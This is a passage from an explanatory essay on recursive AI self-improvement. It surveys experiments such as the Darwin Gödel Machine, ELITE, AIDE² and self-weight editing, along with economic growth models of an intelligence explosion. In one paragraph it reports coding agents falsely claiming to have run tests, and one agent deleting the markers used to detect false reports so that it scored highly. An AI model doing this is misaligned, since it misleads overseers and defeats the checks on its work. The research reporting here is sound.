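Lenat gave two explanations for why this line of work stalled. In 1984, he and John Seely Brown argued that AM had benefited from a close fit between mathematics and the programming language LISP. A mathematical concept took only a few lines of LISP, and a small random change to those lines often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics needed much more code, and random changes usually turned them into nonsense. Eurisko's named fields helped only while they suited the subject. Lenat later put more weight on the program's lack of knowledge. A program learns most easily what is close to the knowledge it already has, and Eurisko had so little that it ran out of discoveries within its reach. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

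If the second explanation is right, Eurisko failed to bootstrap because it started with too little knowledge. This is much less of a problem for a language model, which starts with extensive knowledge of programming and most other subjects.

### Rewriting the software around a model

In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues tested self-rewriting code with the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. They wrote a short program, the improver, that took another program and a way of scoring it, prompted GPT-4 for several better versions, and returned the best. They then ran the improver on its own code for a few rounds, scoring each version by how well it improved other programs. GPT-4 produced standard search methods, such as keeping a population of candidates and combining the good ones. On one type of logic puzzle not used in the process, programs from the original improver scored 21% and programs from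 the revised one scored 75%. On another problem, the gain was less than two points. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the improver got worse from round to round. Because the language model itself never changed, Zelikman and colleagues did not call the process full recursive self-improvement.

The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 used tests in place of the proofs that the original Gödel machine required. It started with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive and had it study some of its failures and rewrite its own code. The system then tested the new version on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from open-source projects. New versions that still worked went into the archive, even if they scored below their parents, because a poor version sometimes led to a good one. After 80 rounds,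 the best agent solved 50% of the problems, up from 20%. Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, describes failures in its work on self-improvement, including changes that passed benchmarks but failed in real use.

The DGM's designers had a problem similar to Eurisko's dishonest heuristic. Some agents reported running tests they had not run, so the designers began scoring agents on whether they avoided this. One agent then got a high score by removing the markers used to detect false reports.

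Most of the DGM's effort goes into testing. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent could improve without such tests. In each generation of their system, ELITE, the current agent proposes seven changes and builds a separate version for each. It then reads the seven versions, decides which ideas would work together, and writes a new agent that combines them. Fixed checks confirm that the new agent runs, but nothing in the loop measures whether it solves more problems. Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and with the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which chooses parents by how well their descendants do. All three started from the same agent and used the same fixed language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

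| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours | $8 |

The DGM and HGM used the 60 SWE-bench Pro problems to choose between agents, so their high scores on that benchmark come partly from selection on the same problems. They gained almost nothing on the other two benchmarks, which none of the systems had seen. ELITE improved on all three without prior exposure to any of them. Self-improvement scores in general, including the DGM's original rise from 20% to 50%, may be inflated by this kind of selection.

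In the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, however, most of ELITE's gain came from one update. Five of the ten generations produced an accepted agent. The first accepted update raised the number of solved problems from 36 to 49 out of 60. The other four together added only three more, and two of them made the agent worse. Six of the seven changes in the first successful round each produced nearly the same improvement on their own, which suggests that the starting agent had faults that almost any competent revision would fix. When Ren and colleagues started from an established agent running on the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the gains were smaller but more gradual. The number of solved problems rose from 43 to 44 after the first accepted update, 48 after the third and 50 after the sixth.

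*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest of the 2026 runs, which used a system called AIDE². The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on AI research tasks, such as training a small model to do well on some measure. The agent can see its score on public data, but it is graded on private data. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one's code, and the system keeps a rewrite only if the private grade goes up. Every version gets the same budget, so none can win by using more.

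AIDE² ran for eight days without human help. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, the system accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The accepted changes were sensible engineering. The first version always built on its best solution so far, but the last kept several approaches going at once. It also replaced the full history in every prompt with short summaries, which left more of the budget for trying things. However, one new rule, meant to avoid solutions that had scored well by luck, never changed a choice when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on later runs.

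After an eight-day run, the final agent matched or beat a commercial research agent on four outside benchmarks. People at the company Weco had developed the commercial agent over two years. Comparing the eight days with the two years overstates the speedup, because the commercial agent did the rewriting in the outer loop, so the run built on those two years of human work. The run also started from a deliberately simplified agent, and about three fifths of the rise in the grade only brought that agent level with the commercial one. The version accepted at step 47 did better than the final version on two of the four benchmarks, so the second half of the run may have produced little general improvement.

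### Changing the model

None of these systems changed the language model they used. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, affected the training of the models it ran on. It had Gemini models propose changes to a program, scored the results automatically, and gave the best programs back to the models as starting points. AlphaEvolve sped up one part of Gemini's training code by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

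This closed a loop through a frontier model, but the gain was tiny. If a training run takes 90 days, a 1% saving is less than a day. In terms of the compiler example, AlphaEvolve mostly reduced the computing power needed to train the next version. It didn't make the model better at proposing programs, unless Google used the saved computing power to train a better one. Google DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that a full turn of the loop took months.

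Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, took the more direct route of letting a model edit its own parameters. They gave an open 27-billion-parameter model access to its parameters, its graded answers to mathematics problems, and a limited number of chances to run itself. They blocked all ordinary training, so the model had to work out what was wrong, write code to change its parameters and test the result.

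The model found that most of its failures were unfinished answers. In one session with a tight length limit, 80.5% of its answers hit the limit, but 96% of those it completed were correct. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, found a pattern that distinguished them, and tried weakening that pattern in different layers. Its early attempts made the results worse, but a small change to the eighth layer helped.

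In a later series of eight sessions, the model submitted an edit in three and withdrew its edit in the other five. The best edit added the same small amount to one group of settings throughout the model, and raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The gain came largely from stopping the model from repeating itself, and there is little sign that the model learned any new mathematics. The gains did not compound, because every session started from the original parameters. Fan and colleagues say that the edited model could run the next session, which would test whether gains can compound.

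They also damaged a copy of the model by replacing a small block of numbers with noise, which left it unable to solve anything. The undamaged model found the faulty part and reduced the extreme values, but it also changed 19 parts that were not faulty. Together, these changes brought the copy's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. When the researchers applied only the change to the faulty part, accuracy reached 55%.

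Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4-billion and 9-billion models added random noise to themselves. The 4-billion model withdrew its changes, but the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. These results fit the idea of a threshold below which self-modification does harm, as do STOP's results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the comparison across sizes rests on very few sessions. In the one session where the 27-billion model worked on itself under the same conditions as the smaller ones, it also failed to find an improvement, though it withdrew its edit.

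The experiment weakens the view that a language model cannot inspect itself in the way Yudkowsky imagined for a seed AI. The model could measure its parameters and use what it found, although it could not read them like source code. So far, it has used this ability only to fix simple faults.

### What checking costs

An improvement slows a project down if finding it takes more resources than it saves. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured the resources used to find improvements by agents that learn while working through a series of tasks. They compared six approaches on 105 software tasks and 89 command-line tasks, using two language models. Three of the approaches generated new versions of the agent's skills or harness and tested them on earlier tasks. Testing accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the resources these three used for self-improvement. On one series, a method called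 EvoSkill used 497 million tokens (the units of text that language models process) to retest old versions and 182 million to do the tasks.

A much simpler method matched or beat the three elaborate methods in every setting and used 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens. After every four tasks, the agent looked at recent failures and revised a page or two of notes to itself, without testing the new notes. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, this method raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 percentage points and used 3.6% more tokens.

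The experiment is somewhat unfair to the elaborate methods. The software tasks came in chains of only 15, and at the end of each chain the agents lost what they had learned, so an expensive improvement could be used on only a few tasks. A company that used it on millions of tasks could easily recover the cost. The result is more worrying for a system meant to go through many rounds of improvement quickly, because every round adds the cost of testing.

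Both the notes and ELITE show that a system can test its changes less, but it will then sometimes accept changes that make it worse. It still needs some checks. When Ren and colleagues removed ELITE's simple checks on whether a new agent would run, its average score on SWE-bench Pro fell to 59.4%, slightly below where it had started.

Ease of testing has also determined where people attempt self-improvement. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 recent systems and found that 69% aimed at something a machine could check automatically, such as whether a program passed its tests. In a wider count of 55 self-improvement loops, 53 were in areas where a computer could run a test or simulation or try to reproduce a known result. Law and history had almost none, even though language models contain a lot of information about both. Much of AI research is easy to check, but a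 new training method for a large model may take weeks and a great deal of computing power to test.

### Whether the improver improves

A better coding agent might also be better at rewriting coding agents, since both jobs involve programming. The DGM's designers relied on this and tested it with a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version improved less than the full system, which is some evidence that the later agents were better improvers, although the DGM's archive and its rules for choosing parents stayed the same throughout. But a high score is an unreliable guide to this ability, since work on the HGM found, according to Liu and colleagues, that an agent's own score can differ considerably from how well its descendants do.

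Srikanth and colleagues ran the comparison more carefully in what they call an ignition test. They took the agent that AIDE² had produced by step 47 and put it in charge of the outer loop, where it proposed rewrites of a copy of itself. They compared it with the commercial agent that had previously done this job. Each improver had three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The new improver's runs ended at an average grade of 0.780 and the old one's at 0.782. The new improver got close to its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, which might mean it was faster. Srikanth and colleagues called the result inconclusive because there were few runs and a lot of random variation, and said a decisive test would cost too much.

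The clearest positive result comes from Tan and colleagues. Their system uses a higher-level policy to choose whether to collect new training data, change the harness or train the model, and it can revise that policy after each stage. The language model being improved plays every role, so no stronger model is helping. Liu and colleagues report that when two copies continued from the same point, the one with a revised improver gained 7.2 points in the second stage and the one without gained 4.9. After five stages, their total gains were 26.2 and 20.7 points, respectively.

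Revising the improver helped, but the gains shrank from stage to stage in both copies because the problem got harder faster than the improver got better. Tan and colleagues counted the resources used to revise the improver separately and left them out of the comparison, so some of the advantage may have come from extra resources. The experiment is good evidence that the improver can improve, but it shows no sign of acceleration.

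### Tests of research skill

These experiments ran for days on small budgets, and perhaps the gains faded because the models were not yet good enough at research. Researchers can test that ability without building a self-improvement loop. Two tests from October 2026 seem to give opposite results.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments. They wrote eight research tasks, such as selecting data for training a language model. The model under test read the task, described an experiment in words and drew conclusions from the results. A separate agent, the same in every run, did all the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

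The main measure is how much computing time a model needs to reach a given score, compared with an expert. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about one thirtieth as much. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that.

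The models' final scores, by contrast, show no acceleration. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. Both trends can be true because progress on a task usually slows toward the end. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of the final score in 20 hours and spends another 20 on the last 5%. A model that is only slightly better throughout might reach the expert's final score in 20 hours, making it twice as efficient by this measure, and then improve very little in the remaining time. For self-improvement, efficiency matters if computing power limits research, while the final score matters more if the problem is finding ideas that go further.

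Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether AI models could find new ideas in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found but the models had not seen. Neither model succeeded.

The two tests differ mainly in how much the researchers had settled before the model began. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, and a model could do well by trying sensible variations and learning from the scores. The models in Epoch AI's test had to come up with the approach themselves.

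Other evidence supports the distinction between working on a clear problem and finding a good one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on this kind of evaluation, says the agents lack creativity and judgment, and leaves open how soon better training might supply them. Two papers is a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question differently.

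Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose experiments based on seven recent papers on language processing. Other models judged 194 of the 415 proposals to be sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Kanke could not show that the models' top-ranked choices among their own proposals were better than the ones they wrote first. Anthropic has a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's preferred answers 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

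Weak judgment matters less when each experiment takes little compute, because a system can try everything. AIDE² made real progress even though 92 of its 99 attempts failed. Weak judgment matters much more when each attempt is a large training run.

### The objection from sixty years of failure

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the evidence so far counts against an intelligence explosion. Sixty years after Good described one, no system had shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human direction. In experiments, performance improved modestly over one or two rounds and then leveled off. People made every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025, and they also chose what the self-improving programs could change and what counted as success.

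The sixty-year record is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because for most of that time no program could write useful code and nobody could run the experiment properly. Eurisko was a serious attempt, but it had almost none of the knowledge that a language model starts with. The relevant record is only a few years long, and its systems have been improving quickly.

Some of El Louadi's claims no longer hold. AIDE² made seven successive improvements over 85 steps without human intervention, which is more than one or two rounds, and the improvements carried over to problems it had not practiced on. Tan and colleagues' results also go beyond what he said had happened, because the system improved its own way of making improvements and did better as a result.

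The claims about open-endedness and human direction have held up much better. People chose the tasks and tests in all these experiments, and usually the basic design of the loop. Nobody has yet reported a run in which the improver kept improving by larger amounts each round. Epoch AI's result suggests that models still have trouble inventing the kind of method that has driven progress in AI, although that could change with the next generation.

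El Louadi also argues that a self-improving technology should need less and less effort for each gain, and that AI has needed more. He points out that annual spending on AI research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. MMLU is a poor measure of this because scores were approaching the maximum. But the basic concern doesn't depend on MMLU. The experiments so far are too short and too small to show whether the ability to do research can grow faster than its difficulty.

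## Mathematical models of how fast self-improvement could go

Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on how much each gain adds to a system's research ability and how much harder the next gain is to find. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as the skilled effort that goes into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to further improvement. Suppose a system starts contributing to its own development, which doubles the effort. Progress slows by a third if further improvements become three times as hard to find, but speeds up by a third if they become only one and a half times as hard.

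A year earlier, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky had looked to human evolution for evidence about how much a mind can gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. As far as he could tell, evolving modern humans from the ancestors we share with chimpanzees didn't take exponentially larger brains or exponentially more time for each gain in intelligence. This is some evidence that better minds were not becoming drastically harder to find just below the human level. But natural selection doesn't get better at designing brains as brains improve, so human evolution lacked the feedback loop that Yudkowsky was asking about.

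### The growth equation

To get a speed out of Bostrom's ratio, one has to specify how effort and resistance change as the system improves. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examined the equation that many recent models use for this:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the system's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r. Each doubling requires twice the gain of the last, so it takes less time than the last only if r is greater than 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

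| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years | Growth keeps slowing |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times | 14 years | Growth keeps slowing |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | Exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 7.5 years | Vertical asymptote after 15 years |
| 2 | 0.5 times | 2 years | Vertical asymptote after 2 years |

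When r is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so the growth curve has a vertical asymptote at some date and passes every finite level before then. This makes r = 1 a sharp boundary in the long run. Over ten doublings, it makes little difference which side of the boundary r is on, since an r of 0.9 and an r of 1.1 give times that differ by a factor of less than two.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. An exponential equation also predicts endless growth, but bacteria in a dish run out of food. A self-improving AI might run out of useful training data, or approach the best that neural networks can do on existing chips. The equation must therefore stop describing the system before the date of the asymptote, though it might still fit well over a very large range of capability until it does.

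Some measures can reach infinity without anything strange happening. If A is the average time a system works between mistakes, A becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on that kind of task. Ord makes a similar point about the time horizon, a popular measure developed by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks in the test but could still be poor at learning new skills.

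### Deriving the exponent from the economics of research

To say anything about r, most recent models start from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In this equation, A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labor, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 62%. The exponent β is positive and accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the growth rate of A falls over time if the number of researchers is fixed.

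AI changes this if it can do the researchers' work. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labor it supplies per unit of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. The research labor is then L = CA, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Here r exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra labor from each efficiency gain outweighs the added difficulty of the next. With λ at 0.7, a β of 0.5 gives r = 1.2 and accelerating growth, while a β of 0.9 gives r = 0.8 and a slowdown.

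Ord notes that this models an explosion in labor rather than intelligence, because the system only gets cheaper to run. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive. But the substitution L = CA leaves out human labor, so the model describes what happens after AI has taken over all of the research.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also uses the letter r, but for the returns to research effort, meaning how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software has doubled when it yields as much extra output as running twice as many copies would. In Jones's terms, the returns are λ/β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, the returns are 1.4, while the exponent in the growth equation is 1.2. Both quantities cross 1 where λ equals β.

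Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same hardware runs two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers needed per doubling, and efficiency in the model approaches infinity at eight months.

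Progress that eventually fizzles out can still be fast at first. If software doubles in the first month after full automation and the returns are 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings give roughly a thirtyfold improvement in ten months.

### Estimates of the returns

Before AI does all the work, researchers can estimate the returns to research by comparing how quickly a field's technology improved with how quickly its human research effort grew. Eth and Davidson report that the efficiency of a typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year, while the computing workforce grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests returns of about 4, though they advise treating this figure with great caution.

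Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used more careful statistical methods. According to Eth and Davidson's summary, the central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates for other software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Most of these figures are above 1, but only image recognition and reinforcement learning are close to modern AI, and the reinforcement learning estimate is about data, not computing power.

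The data behind these estimates are weak. Erdil and colleagues explain that nobody knows what to count as research effort. For a chess program, it could be the few people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing software, and in a young field these numbers can grow at very different rates. Progress in chess may also have come partly from faster computers for experiments, which a count of researchers leaves out. Models that include a measure of research effort frequently fit the data no better than models with λ = 0, in which effort makes no difference. Effort surely does make a difference, so the data provide little information about how large its effect is.

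Eth and Davidson adjusted the estimates by judgment. They first raised them to a range of about 1 to 4, because researchers also improve AI in ways that efficiency measures miss. They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had growing computing power, while a software-only explosion would happen with a fixed amount. The final range spans the threshold. They put the probability of such an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI has fully automated AI research, hardware stays fixed and people do not intervene.

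Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to treating AI labor as a single quantity. If more workers could always make up for less skill, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In the model, if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power is spread over more and more tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

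Using recent trends, Tadepalli estimated returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that varied all the inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time. The model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not what they need for experiments and training, so this figure is not an estimate of the chance of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

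Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep growth from slowing. They multiply the strengths of the links in each feedback loop, then add the results. Suppose 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable AI speeds up the discovery of algorithms by 0.8%. This loop contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If 1% better algorithms also directly help researchers discover new ones 0.5% faster, the total is 0.9, and growth slows because the total is below 1.

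Cunningham and colleagues' condition is met if a one-point rise on a common index of AI capability makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the present figure at 9%, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and think it has been rising. This is consistent with Tadepalli's result because they consider how much AI helps now, while Tadepalli considers where current trends would eventually lead if they continued.

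Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, used this kind of model to forecast how fast AI would progress after it had fully automated AI research. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at the recent pace would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would happen in that time.

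These probabilities depend on the initial speedup, the returns, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. To estimate the limit, the two forecasters interviewed people about how much more efficient than the brain AI could become, then asked others to review the guesses. One of them agreed with a critic that the range for the limit should have been much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The forecast is best read as what two well-informed people believe, worked out consistently.

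### How long each round takes

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, but in practice it comes in rounds. The length of one round, called the generation time, greatly affects the mathematics.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave a simple example in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose that the speed of computers doubles every two years and AIs take over the research that keeps this going. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run on computers that are twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in one year, the following one in six months, and so on. The total is

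2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

and the model has an asymptote at year 4.

Suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips. The first four doublings go as before, and computers are 16 times faster after 3.75 years. The fifth doubling would have taken six weeks but now takes three months, as does every later one. From then on, speed grows 16-fold every year but never becomes infinite. At year 4, when Solomonoff's computers would become infinitely fast, these are 32 times faster than at the start.

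Ord proved a general version of this result. Let T_n be the length of the nth round and let ΔA_n be the gain in capability during that round. Capability reaches an asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The lengths T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite time.
2. The gains ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … add up to infinity.

Each round of self-improvement adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can pass every level by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds take place before then. If they do, and their total gain has no upper limit, capability passes every level by that date.

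The first condition fails if every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, however large the gains. Capability can still grow faster than any exponential if each round multiplies it by more than the last. In the continuous equation dA/dt = kA^r, such growth always leads to an asymptote. When rounds take time, it normally does not, because an asymptote requires the length of the rounds to shrink toward zero.

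The theorem is of limited use for judging danger. Ord compares two extreme processes to show how much the shrinking of the rounds matters. In one, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. These lengths add up to infinity, so there is no asymptote. But if A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, which take about two years. In the other process, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. Its asymptote is about a century away, and the first thousand rounds add only about 7.5 to A. The process without an asymptote would be far more dangerous to people living through it.

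The length of the rounds and the gain in each one therefore matter more than whether there is an asymptote. Ord expects both to run into limits. An AI can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but this changes only a small part of the system, and the gains would probably run out soon if the underlying model stayed the same. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

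Ord thinks growth might start as an exponential at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortens the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential when the rounds can get no shorter, and finally level off. He adds that even a tenfold speedup with no change in the shape of the curve would be dangerous, because it would pack a decade of progress into each year.

Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about shortening the rounds, since a company could use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, even an unlimited series of runs would take only eight months in total. But by the twentieth run, the company would have to train a model in about six hours, and any efficiency gain used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve the models. Even if a complete explosion is unrealistic,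 the first ten runs would take less than eight months and could produce a great deal of progress.

### Harder ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argued that good ideas become harder to find, so research is unlikely to sustain the accelerating growth that an intelligence explosion needs. The standard example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

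In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reply that AI systems that do research are much easier to multiply than human researchers. A company could run about 20 times as many copies within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware. This answers the objection only for a time. If research then speeds up, the next 18-fold increase will be needed much sooner than four decades later.

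A better reply uses the same example. Research effort grew 18-fold, a little more than four doublings, while chips doubled about 20 times. This gives returns of about 5, far above the threshold. Eth and Davidson report similar figures of about 7 for computing hardware historically and 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. They warn that these may be too high, because factories also improved through experience and scale. The comparison with software is also imperfect, since much of the increase in hardware research spending paid for more expensive experiments, whereas a software explosion would depend on research labor. Still, chips are one of the best-known cases of ideas getting harder to find, and their record would be compatible with an explosion if the chips themselves supplied the research effort.

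The equation already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find through β, which prevents an explosion only if it is larger than λ. Thorstad's argument is stronger as a claim about how long an explosion could last. The returns must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches the best possible performance on the available hardware, and nobody knows how far away that is.

### Experiments that need computing power

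Another weakness of the efficiency model is that AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. If computing power is fixed, a laboratory with a thousand times as much research labor may not be able to run many more experiments.

The effect depends on how easily labor can replace computing power in research, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the two contribute equally at the start, and research labor then grows a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed. If they are close complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, research output less than doubles. If they are good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, output rises about 266-fold.

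Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, labor and computing power appeared to be substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, which makes a realistic experiment more expensive, the two appeared to be complements. The question remains open because these results conflict and four companies provide very little data, especially as Anthropic began only in 2021 and DeepSeek in 2023.

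Eth and Davidson argue that AI could get around a shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and better researchers could avoid faulty experiments and stop the rest as soon as the answer was clear. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

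Efficiency gains let a company run more experiments only if the experiments stay the same size. If a useful experiment has to be one hundredth the size of the best model, and the company always uses its efficiency gains to train a bigger model, then the experiments grow as fast as the efficiency gains and the company can run no more of them than before. Past researchers may also have found many easy improvements because each increase in computing power let them explore a new scale. Eth and Davidson give this problem as one reason for their lower estimate of the returns.

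### Research that has to happen in sequence

Extra copies of an AI are less useful if each insight depends on the one before. A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how severe this can be. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and N workers can divide the rest, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 10% of the work must be done in sequence, ten workers finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, a thousand finish 9.9 times as fast, and the speedup stays below ten however many workers are added.

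Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applied this idea to people who direct AI agents. In Liang's model, an AI handles the routine decisions in a project, but a person has to specify the new ones and check the results. If even 1% of the decisions are new, the person's work eventually grows in proportion to the size of the project. Better agents reduce the amount of human work, but it still grows in proportion to the project. Liang considers this consistent with the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years, and thinks the chain of insights explains why that progress would not take only months.

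Liang's conclusion follows largely from the assumption that a constant share of decisions needs a person, and the model excludes AIs that work without human direction. It therefore supports the objection to an explosion only indirectly. But AIs doing research without people would face the same problem if their discoveries had to come in a certain order. In Jones's equation, λ would then fall toward zero as the number of copies grew, the exponent 1 + λ − β would fall toward 1 − β, and growth would slow. Most of the models rule this out by keeping λ constant.

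One reply is that AI can think faster as well as run in more copies. A company that used its efficiency gains for speed would shorten every thinking step, including those that must be done in order. A more intelligent researcher may also need fewer steps. Neither speed nor intelligence helps much when long experiments must be run one after another, so this objection and the one about computing power are stronger in combination.

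### Seven possible frictions

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow the path from AGI to superintelligence. Each corresponds roughly to something in the growth models, though they aren't expressed in terms of Jones's equation.

| Friction | What it would change in the models | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data run out | Better algorithms add less capability | Simulations and data that AI produces itself |
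| AI needs too much money, energy and hardware | Computing power C stops growing | Income from AI and more efficient software |
| Neural networks prove insufficient | Capability A reaches a ceiling | Research on other approaches, with help from AI |
| Research gets harder | β is high | Better hypotheses and cheaper AI researchers |
| AI cannot form new concepts | Each system reaches a ceiling near human level | Large groups of AIs, or learning by interacting with the world |
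| Nobody can reliably evaluate superhuman work | Fewer changes are real improvements, and rounds take longer | AI that helps to create and run evaluations |
| People deliberately slow AI down | People limit C or lengthen the rounds | Commercial pressure and international rivalry |

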